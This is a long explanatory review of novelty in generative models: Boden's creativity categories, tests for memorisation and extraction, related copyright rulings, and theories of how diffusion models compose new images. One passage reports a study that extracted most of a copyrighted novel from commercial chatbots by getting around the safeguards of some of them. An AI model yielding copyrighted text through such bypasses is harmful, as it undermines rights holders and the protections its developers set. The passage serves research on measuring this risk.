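A part can also be a feature of a whole work, such as its tone. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, represent each work as a list of numbers, one for each feature. Suppose there are only two poems, scored for formality and gloom as (0, 0) and (10, 10). A generator that splices takes each feature from one poem or the other, so it can also make (0, 10), an informal but gloomy poem. A generator that blends takes weighted averages of whole poems, so it can make (5, 5). A generator that splices and then blends can make a poem with any pair of scores from 0 to 10.

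Liang and Lu assume that running a generator on its own output adds nothing new. Under this assumption, the existing works determine everything the generator could ever make, which is a precise version of the sceptic's idea. In this example, though, the generator could still make infinitely many poems besides the original two. The sceptic is right about one limit, since the generator can't make a poem with a gloominess of 12. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems have such limits. Liang and Lu note that their definition could describe human creative work equally well.

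### New to whom, and in what way?

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically new if it is new to the person who has it, and historically new if nobody has had it before. Calculus was new to Newton even if Leibniz developed it first. For a generative model, the nearest equivalent of psychological novelty is output that wasn't in the training data. A language model could therefore write a sentence that is new in this sense even though somebody has said it before.

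Boden also describes three ways of producing new ideas:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Shakespeare's Macbeth describes sleep as someone knitting up a frayed sleeve.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules. English grammar allows any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens made use of this when he called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner".
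- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules themselves. If organic molecules must be open strings of carbon atoms, benzene can't be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that restriction and proposed that it was one.

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins objected that transformation is just exploration at a higher level, where a person searches among sets of rules instead of among ideas. Boden's answer is that exploration keeps the rules of a style, while transformation changes some of them. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which turns her categories into search procedures for language models, makes the same distinction. But Boden concedes that the distinction isn't sharp. Any change to the rules, however trivial, allows something that wasn't possible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was fundamental.

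Combination is also hard to separate from exploration. Dickens explored English grammar by combining familiar adjectives. Boden replies that associations between ideas work differently from grammar-like rules, which seems right, although a good sentence usually needs both.

This may explain why researchers classify the same machines differently. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* emphasises recombination, while *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) holds that generative models mainly explore, moving through coherent possibilities that the training data doesn't explicitly contain. A red 5 fits both descriptions because it combines a shape with a colour and is also an unvisited point in the space of coloured digits.

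A sceptic could still object that generative models combine and explore but never transform, but this is a much weaker objection than the original one. Boden thinks the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do is exploration, including most of what Mozart did. Claims of transformation do deserve checking. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) rejects one because the program only recombined its users' inputs under fixed rules.

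### Noise, value and intention

If each pixel in a 64 by 64 grid is made black or white by a coin toss, there are 2<sup>4096</sup> possible pictures, or about 10<sup>1233</sup>. The resulting picture is almost certainly new, but it is worthless. Kant had this problem in mind when he wrote that there can be "original nonsense", and most psychologists who define creativity require a product to be valuable as well as new.

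Noise also shows why rearranging old parts can be an achievement. Nearly every arrangement of black and white pixels looks like static, so someone who arranges them into a recognisable face has found a very rare arrangement.

In 2009 Boden thought this kind of selection was the hard part for computers. A program could produce new combinations endlessly, but it lacked the knowledge of the world that people use to find the interesting ones. Language models have since learned a great deal of that knowledge from text. Boden also described a program by Karl Sims that could nest one piece of picture-making code inside another, and called it "almost too transformational". Its pictures sometimes looked nothing like the ones they came from, but people who tried to steer it towards particular colours or shapes soon got features they didn't want.

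Not everyone agrees that creativity requires value. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that fails because it kills its victims too quickly. They think it could still be creative, though it's no good even as a torture device.

Other philosophers say that only an agent can be creative, and some add that the agent must act intentionally. Few people would call a snowflake creative, even if its shape is new and beautiful, or praise a snowboarder for a pattern she left in the snow without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that existing AI systems may meet several proposed conditions for creativity but not agency, because the praise for their work seems to belong to the people who built them. Ada Lovelace made a related point in 1843, when she said that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate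 anything". Boden replies that a program can surpass its programmer. Harold Cohen, who wrote the drawing program AARON, rated it above himself as a colourist, calling it world-class and himself first-class.

Shakeri (2026) draws on Heidegger for another objection in *The Metaphysics We Train*. He grants that machine learning works, but argues that its systems care about nothing and so can't question the goals they optimise.

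If creativity requires agency or care, a generative model may not be creative. Its output can still be new, just as a snowflake's shape can be new without anyone intending it. Intending to make something new doesn't guarantee novelty either. The painter in Martin and Deutscher's example meant to invent a farmyard but painted one he had seen as a child.

### Testing for novelty

Researchers can test whether an output is new without deciding whether its maker is creative. One way is to measure its distance from every item in the training data and keep the smallest. For an output *x* and training items *x<sub>i</sub>*:

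$$\text{novelty}(x) = \min_i\, d(x, x_i)$$

Deschenaux and colleagues compared their generated faces with the nearest training photographs. A generator trained on only 5,000 faces seemed to have memorised some of them, but generators trained on larger sets did more than reproduce their training faces.

The result depends on how we measure distance. Shifting a photograph slightly to the left can change most of its pixels without making a new picture, so researchers usually compare features that a network has learned to recognise. Random noise is also very far from the training pictures, so a large distance alone doesn't show that a generator has made something new. It helps to compare the generator's pictures with real photographs it never trained on. If its pictures are as convincing as those photographs and typically just as far from the training set, the generator isn't merely copying.

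Distance also doesn't show how much an output depends on a particular work. To judge this, Liang and Lu ask whether the generator could have made the output without the work, and they propose this as a test of copyright infringement. Suppose four works score 0, 4, 6 and 10 on some feature, and a generator can only blend them. It needs the work at 10 to produce an 8, because without it the highest score it could reach is 6. It can still produce a 5 if any one of the four is removed. An output can therefore depend on a work that it doesn't closely resemble. Checking this by experiment would take a lot of computing for a large model, since researchers might have to retrain it without the work.

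One test of novelty is to ask a network for a combination that was missing from its training data. The network can't pass by copying, because it never saw the combination, or by producing noise, because the answer has to be correct. *Seeking the Building Blocks of Visual Imagery and Creativity* (2021) describes a network that failed this test. It trained on red digits from 0 to 4 and green digits from 5 to 9, and in 150 attempts it never produced a green digit from 0 to 4 or a red one from 5 to 9.

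*GENESIS* probably succeeded partly because its training pictures were more informative. It had seen 5s in four other colours and the other nine digits in red, whereas the 2021 network had seen each digit in only one colour, so nothing in its data showed that shape and colour could vary separately. A model may therefore need to see many combinations before it can make a new one. This test works less well for poems, which have no correct answer.

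The hardest test is whether a model can find something true that nobody knew. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers wrote a family of programs called BACON that derived Boyle's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. By Boden's definitions, these results were new to the programs but not historically new. The programmers had also told BACON to look for mathematical relationships, and Boden notes that thinking to look for them was arguably the greater discovery.

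Rediscovery would be weaker evidence from a language model, which has probably read about Kepler. Researchers could instead train a model only on texts written before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery, although they would have to make sure no later text had slipped in. Solving an open mathematical problem largely avoids this difficulty, provided nobody had already published the answer somewhere obscure. A proof can also use only old axioms and rules of inference and still establish something nobody knew.

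## How much of their training data do generative models keep as copies?

A network that can draw a red 5 that wasn't in its training data may also have kept exact copies of other pictures that were. Language models and image generators can reproduce some of their training data, including a few books almost whole, but they can't reproduce most of it.

### Measuring memorisation

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a passage if someone could reconstruct the passage by examining the model in any way. The passage is extractable if the model will output it. Extraction is therefore evidence of memorisation, but a failed attempt at extraction doesn't rule memorisation out.

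The standard test for verbatim memorisation uses 100 tokens of training text. Researchers give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In the simplest version, the model always picks the likeliest next token, so the answer is yes or no. But language models usually choose partly at random, so a passage may come out on some attempts and not on others. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that a prompt yields the passage. Write *a* for the prompt and *x<sub>1</sub>* to *x<sub>n</sub>* for the tokens that should follow:

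$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(x_k \mid a, x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$$

If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, *p* is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005, and the exact passage will appear about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if *p* is at least 0.001. A 50-token passage reaches that threshold only if the model gives the right tokens a probability of about 87% on average, and ordinary prose is much less predictable than that.

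A model that replaces a comma with a semicolon has still copied the passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of memorisation by adding up the probabilities of all continuations that differ from the original by only a few tokens. When prompted with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, had a 14% chance of continuing it exactly, but a 36% chance of producing either the exact text or one of two close variants. Its most likely continuation was one of the variants, so a test that checked only whether that continuation matched the original exactly would have recorded a failure. For another model, OLMo 2 32B, allowing close variants raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from 1.42% to 2.57%.

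A model can also produce a training passage without having memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model that can add may give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 sequences that a model could complete word for word, removed every exact occurrence from the training data and trained a new model without them. The new model could still complete a significant share of the sequences. It may have learned from near-copies, or the sequences may have been easy to predict.

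*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends measuring the probability that a model generates similar text it never trained on, and claiming extraction only for passages with a higher probability than such text would reach. Cooper and colleagues ran a similar check in 2025 with a novel published after the models they tested were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated.

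### From short passages to whole books

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from a language model in 2021 and training images from image generators in 2023. The same year, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text, including one passage of just over 4,000 characters copied exactly. These experiments showed that models can keep copies of some training data, but not how much of any particular work they keep.

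In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated how much of the book lay in at least one extractable continuation. Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and almost all of *1984*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by a writer suing Meta, the figure was below 0.4% in the models they compared.

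Models of similar size also differed in how much text could be extracted from them. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B. Longer prompts could reveal more. Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

These tests kept giving the model more of the real book. Cooper and colleagues instead gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and then fed its own output back to it. They had to supply the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter. It produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

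Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing their training text, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

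Even in these tests, most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text, although the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. The figure for GPT-4.1 is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter.

GPT-4.1 produced no long passages matching *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote its own version of an early scene, with the same characters and a pale figure emerging from the trees. It had kept the gist of the scene, but the output doesn't show whether it had also kept the wording.

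### How much could a model store?

Morris and colleagues estimated the storage capacity of language models by training small ones on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits each, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. If a trained model's predictions let someone encode a string in 200 bits, the model must hold the other 504. The researchers added up these amounts over all the strings and used more and more strings until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

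Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. The random-string experiments used models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to models with billions is an extrapolation.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 28.8 billion bits, or less than 0.002 bits for each token of training text.

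Suppose a model that predicts the language well needs an average of 2 bits to store each token exactly. A novel of 100,000 tokens would take up 200,000 bits, so the model could hold about 144,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. Its training text is as long as 150 million such novels, so it could keep at most about 0.1% of that text word for word. But a single novel would need less than a hundred-thousandth of its capacity. A model could therefore retain almost none of its training text word for word and still store nearly all of *Harry Potter*.

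The limit also affects what a model learns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached the limit. With more text than that, they memorised less about each passage and started to learn general patterns. The researchers had removed duplicates, and with enough text the models completed training passages only about as often as passages they had never seen, so the correct completions came from good prediction rather than memorisation.

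### Which items do models memorise?

Real training sets contain many duplicates, and repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation. According to *Position* (2026), a review of research on training, a language model must be trained on a text many times before it can repeat it word for word, and is more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that many websites reproduce.

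But repetition doesn't always lead to memorisation. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models trained with a method that leaves selected tokens out of what the model learns to predict, which makes long sequences harder to memorise. The models showed no verbatim memorisation of test books, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training.

Among items that appear only once, it is less clear which ones a model will copy. A diffusion model that fitted its training pictures perfectly would only ever copy them, but real ones copy some pictures and not others. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, argue that this depends on how many similar pictures surround each one. If there are *P* training pictures, and a randomly chosen picture has a probability *p(x)* of falling close to *x*, the expected number close to *x* is:

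$$n(x) = P \times p(x)$$

If the chance *p(x)* that a training picture falls near *x* is one in a thousand, *x* will have about ten neighbours among 10,000 training pictures, and the model can produce something between them. If *p(x)* is one in a million, *x* probably has no neighbours, and the model's output there will tend to copy a single isolated picture. Merger and Goldt's theory predicts a sharp boundary between these cases, but in their experiments the change was gradual.

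Researchers trained models on small photographs and counted an output as a copy if its distance from the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. The models were more likely to copy pictures that resembled few others in the training set. They copied cars and trucks more than planes and ships, which tend to look alike because of their blue backgrounds. When trained on celebrity portraits, they were more likely to copy those of people wearing hats.

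Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained models on 20,000 different strings, built by applying some rules more often than others. The models copied strings built from common parts earlier in training than strings built from rare ones. With 10,000 celebrity portraits, the models also first copied portraits of people with common combinations of features. Before they copied whole items, the models went through a stage of producing common features too often.

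The two sets of results can both be true because they measure different things. Merger and Goldt measured what share of the outputs closest to a training picture were copies of it, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when each item first appeared among a model's outputs. Suppose a model generates 100,000 portraits, of which 200 are closest to an ordinary training portrait and only one is closest to an unusual training portrait. If 5% of the 200 are copies, the ordinary portrait appears ten times. If the single output closest to the unusual portrait has a 90% chance of being a copy, the unusual portrait appears at most once. The ordinary portrait will probably appear first, despite its much lower copying rate.

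They also defined rarity differently. Merger and Goldt compared pixels, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues looked at how common an item's features were. A photo of a smiling woman with brown hair, for example, may have common features but a very unusual background. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' broader claim that models do not memorise outliers first is still in tension with several earlier studies, which found that rare texts were overrepresented among those that language models had memorised. Researchers could settle much of this by applying both definitions of rarity and both measures of copying to the same models.

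### Does a model contain copies in law?

Courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions in November 2025 about whether generative models keep copies of their training data. In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Ahmed and colleagues report that the court found both the extracted lyrics and the memorised versions inside the model could be infringing copies. The case was under appeal in January 2026.

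The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. London's High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Part of Getty's case also failed because the court lacked jurisdiction over acts outside the UK, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

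The Munich court went further in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against Suno, which makes a song generator. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright in several ways, including by memorising songs in the model. It compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also uses lossy compression. According to The Freelance, this directly contradicts the Getty ruling.

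Researchers can measure how likely a model is to output a particular work, and from what prompts. Courts have to decide whether the information that allows this counts as a copy under a particular statute and, if so, whether an exception permits it. Two judges could therefore accept the same measurements and disagree about the law. Even if they agreed about the law, their verdicts could differ because the cases involved different models and works. Evidence that a language model memorised some lyrics doesn't show that an image generator memorised a photo agency's pictures.

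The comparison with MP3 files is a good reply to the argument that a model contains only numbers, since an MP3 file also contains only numbers. But an MP3 player produces the same song every time, while a model may produce a passage once in a thousand attempts. Cooper and colleagues chose that rate as the threshold for scientific evidence of memorisation, and they note that the law may need a different one. In the United States, two judgments have found that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. The authors who sued did not show in either case that the model could output substantial parts of their books.

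### How much of the output is recitation?

Chatbot users rarely paste in the start of a book and ask for the rest. *Mimir* (2026), which introduces a language model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, reports a test of the model on 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish. The researchers compared the answers with about 141 million training documents and found matches of 50 tokens or more with only two documents. With 2,000 prompts taken from training documents, they found matches that long with 847. Many of the longer matches were code, formulas or sequences of numbers.

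*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares how much copying different types of prompt produce, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that a type of prompt produces as much copying as the openings of training documents do. For near-verbatim copying, ordinary prompts scored between 0.02 and 0.20, but with no prompt or only a minimal one, six of the eight scores were above 0.5. Without a question to answer, a model may be more likely to produce text it has memorized.

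So a model has no fixed share of recitation. Write *P(q)* for how often people use prompt *q*, and *R(q)* for the average share of the resulting text that is copied. If the answers are about equally long, the overall share is:

$$\text{share} = \sum_q P(q)\,R(q)$$

Suppose that users ask for a famous text in 1% of prompts and get answers that are 80% copied, while the other answers are 0.1% copied. The average copied share is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.9%, and almost 90% of that comes from the requests for famous texts. If nobody asked for famous texts, the same model's average would be 0.1%.

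The share also depends on how long a match has to be. Almost any three-word phrase in an answer will have appeared somewhere in the training data, as will almost any three-word phrase a human writes. The evidence suggests that copied passages of 50 tokens or more make up a very small part of what language models write in response to ordinary prompts, although they can make up nearly all of it when someone asks for a book the model has memorised.

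## How does an image generator make a picture it was never shown?

Most pictures from a large image generator don't closely match anything in its training set. This is harder to explain than copying, because a generator that met its training goal perfectly could only output its training pictures. Researchers can now explain in detail how small generators avoid copying, but they disagree about how much of the explanation applies to large ones.

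### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators use diffusion. If we keep adding a little random noise to every pixel in a photograph of a birthday cake, the cake gradually disappears until only static is left. A diffusion model learns to reverse this process.

During training, a network receives pictures with various amounts of noise and estimates what the clean pictures looked like. Training reduces its average squared error. Many clean pictures could have led to the same noisy one, so the answer with the smallest expected error is an average of them all, weighted by how likely each one is. Write *y* for the noisy picture, *σ* for the standard deviation of the noise, and *D(y)* for this average. The difference between *D(y)* and *y* gives the score, the direction in which the picture would become more probable fastest:

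$$s(y) = \nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{D(y) - y}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *p<sub>σ</sub>(y)* is the probability density of *y* among pictures with that much noise, and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase.

To make a picture, the generator starts with pure noise, moves a small step in the direction of the score, lowers the noise level and repeats. Some versions add a little fresh noise at each step. In others, the starting noise determines the result, so researchers can give two generators the same noise and compare their pictures.

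### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

The network trains on a finite set of pictures, *x<sub>1</sub>* to *x<sub>N</sub>*. If these were the only pictures in the world, we could calculate the ideal score exactly:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(x_i - y), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|y - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}$$

Each training picture pulls the noisy picture towards itself, and closer ones have more weight.

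Suppose there are only two training pictures, one of a cake leaning left and one of a cake leaning right. Their weights depend on the gap between their squared distances from the noisy picture. Suppose the left-leaning cake is closer and the gap is 4. When *σ* is 2, the left-leaning cake gets 62% of the weight and the other gets 38%, so the noisy picture moves towards a faint double image. When *σ* is 0.5, the left-leaning cake gets 99.97%. The gap also widens as the picture moves towards the closer cake, which increases that cake's weight further. Once the noise is gone, the picture is an exact copy of one of the training pictures.

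Noising starts from the training pictures, so a perfect reversal must end with them. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) therefore argue in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that any originality must come from the network's failure to learn the ideal score. But most such failures would just produce bad pictures, so the theory has to explain why the network's errors lead to good new ones.

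### Denoising as recall

The ideal denoiser follows almost the same rule as a modern Hopfield network, which also averages stored patterns according to how well they match a cue. The two use identical weights when all the patterns have the same length and *β* equals 1/*σ*². *In Search of Dispersed Memories* (Ambrogioni, 2024) shows that diffusion models trained on a finite set of patterns settle on the same patterns as these networks when the noise is nearly gone. A Hopfield network keeps *β* fixed, while diffusion in effect raises it at every step, moving from a blend of all the stored patterns to a single one.

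This holds for the ideal denoiser, which creates nothing. Ambrogioni argues that recall and creation nonetheless lie on one continuum. A classic Hopfield network stores a memory as a single point and returns to exactly that point. A diffusion model can also learn a continuous region, such as the same cake at every angle of lean. Given a damaged picture of the cake, it would settle somewhere in that region, and the lean could vary from one attempt to the next. He thinks this is closer to how people remember. He also speculates about how a brain could train such a system, perhaps by alternating between noisier and less noisy states.

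### Patches from different pictures

Kamb and Ganguli studied generators built from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. This design has two consequences:

- **Locality.** The network's output at a pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around that pixel.
- **Equivariance.** If the whole input shifts to the left, the output shifts by the same amount. The network therefore can't treat a patch differently because of where it is.

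A network with these limits can't compute the ideal score, because that requires comparing whole pictures. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score it could compute. The formula is nearly the same, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend only on how well the patch around it matches patches from the training pictures. One side of the new picture may best match one training picture while the other side best matches another. Each area moves towards its own best match, so the result is a mosaic of parts from different training pictures.

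With equivariance alone, the generator could only make shifted copies of whole training pictures. With locality alone, it could combine patches from different pictures, but a patch from the top left corner would always stay in the top left corner. With both limits, each patch of the new picture can come from anywhere in any training picture.

A few photographs can produce a very large number of mosaics. Suppose we cut two photographs into 16 patches each and build a mosaic by choosing each patch independently from either photograph, keeping it in its original position. There are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible mosaics, and all but the two original photographs are new. If the patches could also change position, there would be 32 choices for each place and about 10<sup>24</sup> mosaics.

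Most of these would look terrible, with half a candle next to the edge of a plate. In a real generator, every pixel has its own patch, so the patches overlap, which rules out most bad joins. Kamb and Ganguli proved that every pixel in a finished picture from their formula equals the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings. Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. From these, the generator can make any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

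The patterns are easy to count in a one-dimensional version, a ring of 16 black or white pixels with patches of three pixels. Each pixel must have the majority colour of the patch centred on it, so no pixel can differ from both its neighbours. Without this rule there are again 65,536 possible patterns, but only 2,206 satisfy it. The overlap between patches therefore rules out about 97% of the patterns, and 2,204 of the remaining ones are new.

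### How well the theory predicts real pictures

Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, then compared the resulting pictures one by one. They measured agreement with *r*², which is 1 when the prediction accounts for all the variation between pixels. For the best network on each of four sets of small pictures (handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces), they report median values of 0.94 to 0.96 in the abstract. Some figures in the body are lower, down to 0.89. The formula needed only the training pictures and one quantity taken from the trained networks, the size of the patch that affected each pixel at each stage.

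This is unusually strong evidence for a theory of how a network makes something new. Many theories could explain why a generator's pictures vary, but this one predicts which picture each sample of noise will produce.

It also explains why networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, errors that the formula produced too. The patches are large at first, when the generator settles the rough layout, and shrink to less than about five pixels across near the end. By then, one area can become a trouser leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

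Equivariance may also explain why Deschenaux and colleagues' generator could draw circles in positions missing from its training data, since a generator that can put a patch anywhere can also put a small circle anywhere. Convolution isn't equivariant to rotation, which may be why their generators did poorly with rotating objects.

Real convolutional networks aren't fully equivariant, because they usually surround the picture with zeros, which reveal where its edges are. One type of network that generated faces could use these zeros to locate every pixel. Kamb and Ganguli predicted its pictures better with the version of the formula that keeps patches in their original positions, perhaps because eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in every photograph.

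Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* reports that combining many local denoisers produces pictures that look like those from trained networks. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to generators that choose each part of a picture from a fixed set of tokens.

### Does locality come from the network or the pictures?

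Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the training pictures. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar colours and distant pixels are only weakly related. A denoiser that learned this would rely mainly on nearby pixels even if its design didn't require it to.

They compared trained networks with the best possible linear denoiser, called the Wiener filter. It breaks a picture into patterns along which the training pictures vary, and keeps a share of each one. If the training pictures have variance *λ* along some pattern, the share is:

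$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}$$

This is the same weighting as in the example of remembered colours. With a noise variance of 25, the filter keeps 80% of a pattern with a variance of 100, but only about 4% of one with a variance of 1. Lukoianov and colleagues found that this simple filter depends on nearby pixels in much the same way as a trained network does.

Lukoianov and colleagues' best evidence comes from portraits in which every face is centred. They found that the networks' output at one eye also depended on the other eye, as we would expect if the networks had learned that eyes usually match. If convolution caused locality, the output should have depended only on nearby pixels. Their formula, which uses the data to choose the relevant pixels, matched a trained network's scores better than earlier formulas with hand-designed patches did.

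The data can't be the whole explanation either. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several networks on the same 1,000 celebrity portraits and had them all generate pictures from the same noise. The standard network, which shrinks a picture three times before enlarging it, made fairly realistic new faces. With a fourth shrinking step, which lets a larger area affect each pixel, the network mostly copied its training pictures. With only two, the faces were badly distorted. A network with fewer channels, and so less capacity, made blurred faces, although the area affecting each pixel was as large as in the standard network.

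Levine and Weiss also tried networks without locality. When the hidden layers had 1,000 units, the same as the number of portraits, the network copied the portraits. Networks with 500 or 100 units made new faces with less detail. So compression can also prevent copying, much as it does in an autoencoder. Levine and Weiss conclude that a generator succeeds when the limits of its network suit the pictures it has to make. Convolution suits photographs because the structure in photographs is mostly local, so both sides seem to be partly right.

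### Attention and larger parts

Most large image generators also use attention, which breaks the assumption of locality by letting every part of a picture affect every other part directly. When Kamb and Ganguli tested their formula on a network with attention layers, the median *r*² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score that only copies. The network often seemed to have turned part of the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object and smoothed out the background.

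Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* that a final attention layer should arrange local features consistently across the whole picture. They confirmed this on pictures designed to test it. Such a generator might still take its textures and edges from small patches but give the trousers two legs.

In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) found that the local formula works much better on attention networks early in training, with median values of about 0.85 to 0.93. Agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the training pictures and then slowly declined, possibly because the networks were learning to coordinate distant parts of the picture, starting to copy, or both.

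Local processing may matter in large generators too. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still made coherent, high-quality pictures when each attention layer could use only a 13-by-13 window around each position. But information can travel further than one window by passing through many layers, so the result doesn't show that the generator was making mosaics of small patches.

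The parts could also be more abstract than patches of pixels. In Favero's thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), diffusion models learn a hierarchy of small features that make up larger ones. If so, a generator could combine the general form of a cake with the general form of a table without copying the pixels of either from a photograph. Favero shows that the number of examples needed to learn such a hierarchy grows far more slowly than the number of pictures the hierarchy can produce. The theory uses artificial grammars, but experiments with real images and text support one of its predictions about how generation proceeds.

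The exact tests of the patch theory used very small pictures, often 32 pixels across, and no written prompts. The theory doesn't explain how a generator responds to a request for a green banana standing on a piano.

### When copying begins

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues split a collection of celebrity portraits into two sets with no pictures in common and trained a network on each. They repeated this with sets of different sizes, always giving both networks the same starting noise. With 1 to 100 portraits in each set, each network copied its own training portraits, so the outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training portraits but had distorted areas. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, which no longer resembled the portraits in either set.

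Replacing every portrait in the training set barely changed this face, so by Liang and Lu's test it hardly depended on any particular portrait. It still depended on the collection as a whole, since the original and replacement sets contained the same kind of portrait.

This agreement seems odd if generators make mosaics, because two networks trained on different portraits should have different patches. Hunt and colleagues' theory helps explain it by proposing that a local denoiser copies when the patch around a pixel contains enough information to identify a single training picture, and otherwise averages over several.

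Singling out one picture from 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so if a noisy patch supplies 12 bits, the denoiser can identify the picture and will copy from it. With 100,000 training pictures, 12 bits would still leave about 24 candidates, and the denoiser would average them. An average of many similar patches doesn't depend much on which ones were in the training set. When Hunt and colleagues ran their local formula on two separate sets of pictures, the results closely resembled each other and those of the trained networks. "Mosaic" is therefore slightly misleading for large training sets, because many of the pieces may be blends of similar patches rather than copied from a single photograph.

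The number of pictures needed to prevent copying depends on the network. Levine and Weiss's standard network made new faces after training on only 1,000 portraits, but a small change to its design made it copy. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a network of limited size starts to copy when memorising as many examples as it can hold would give a lower training error than learning the general pattern. On artificial data, this rule predicted the network size at which copying became dominant.

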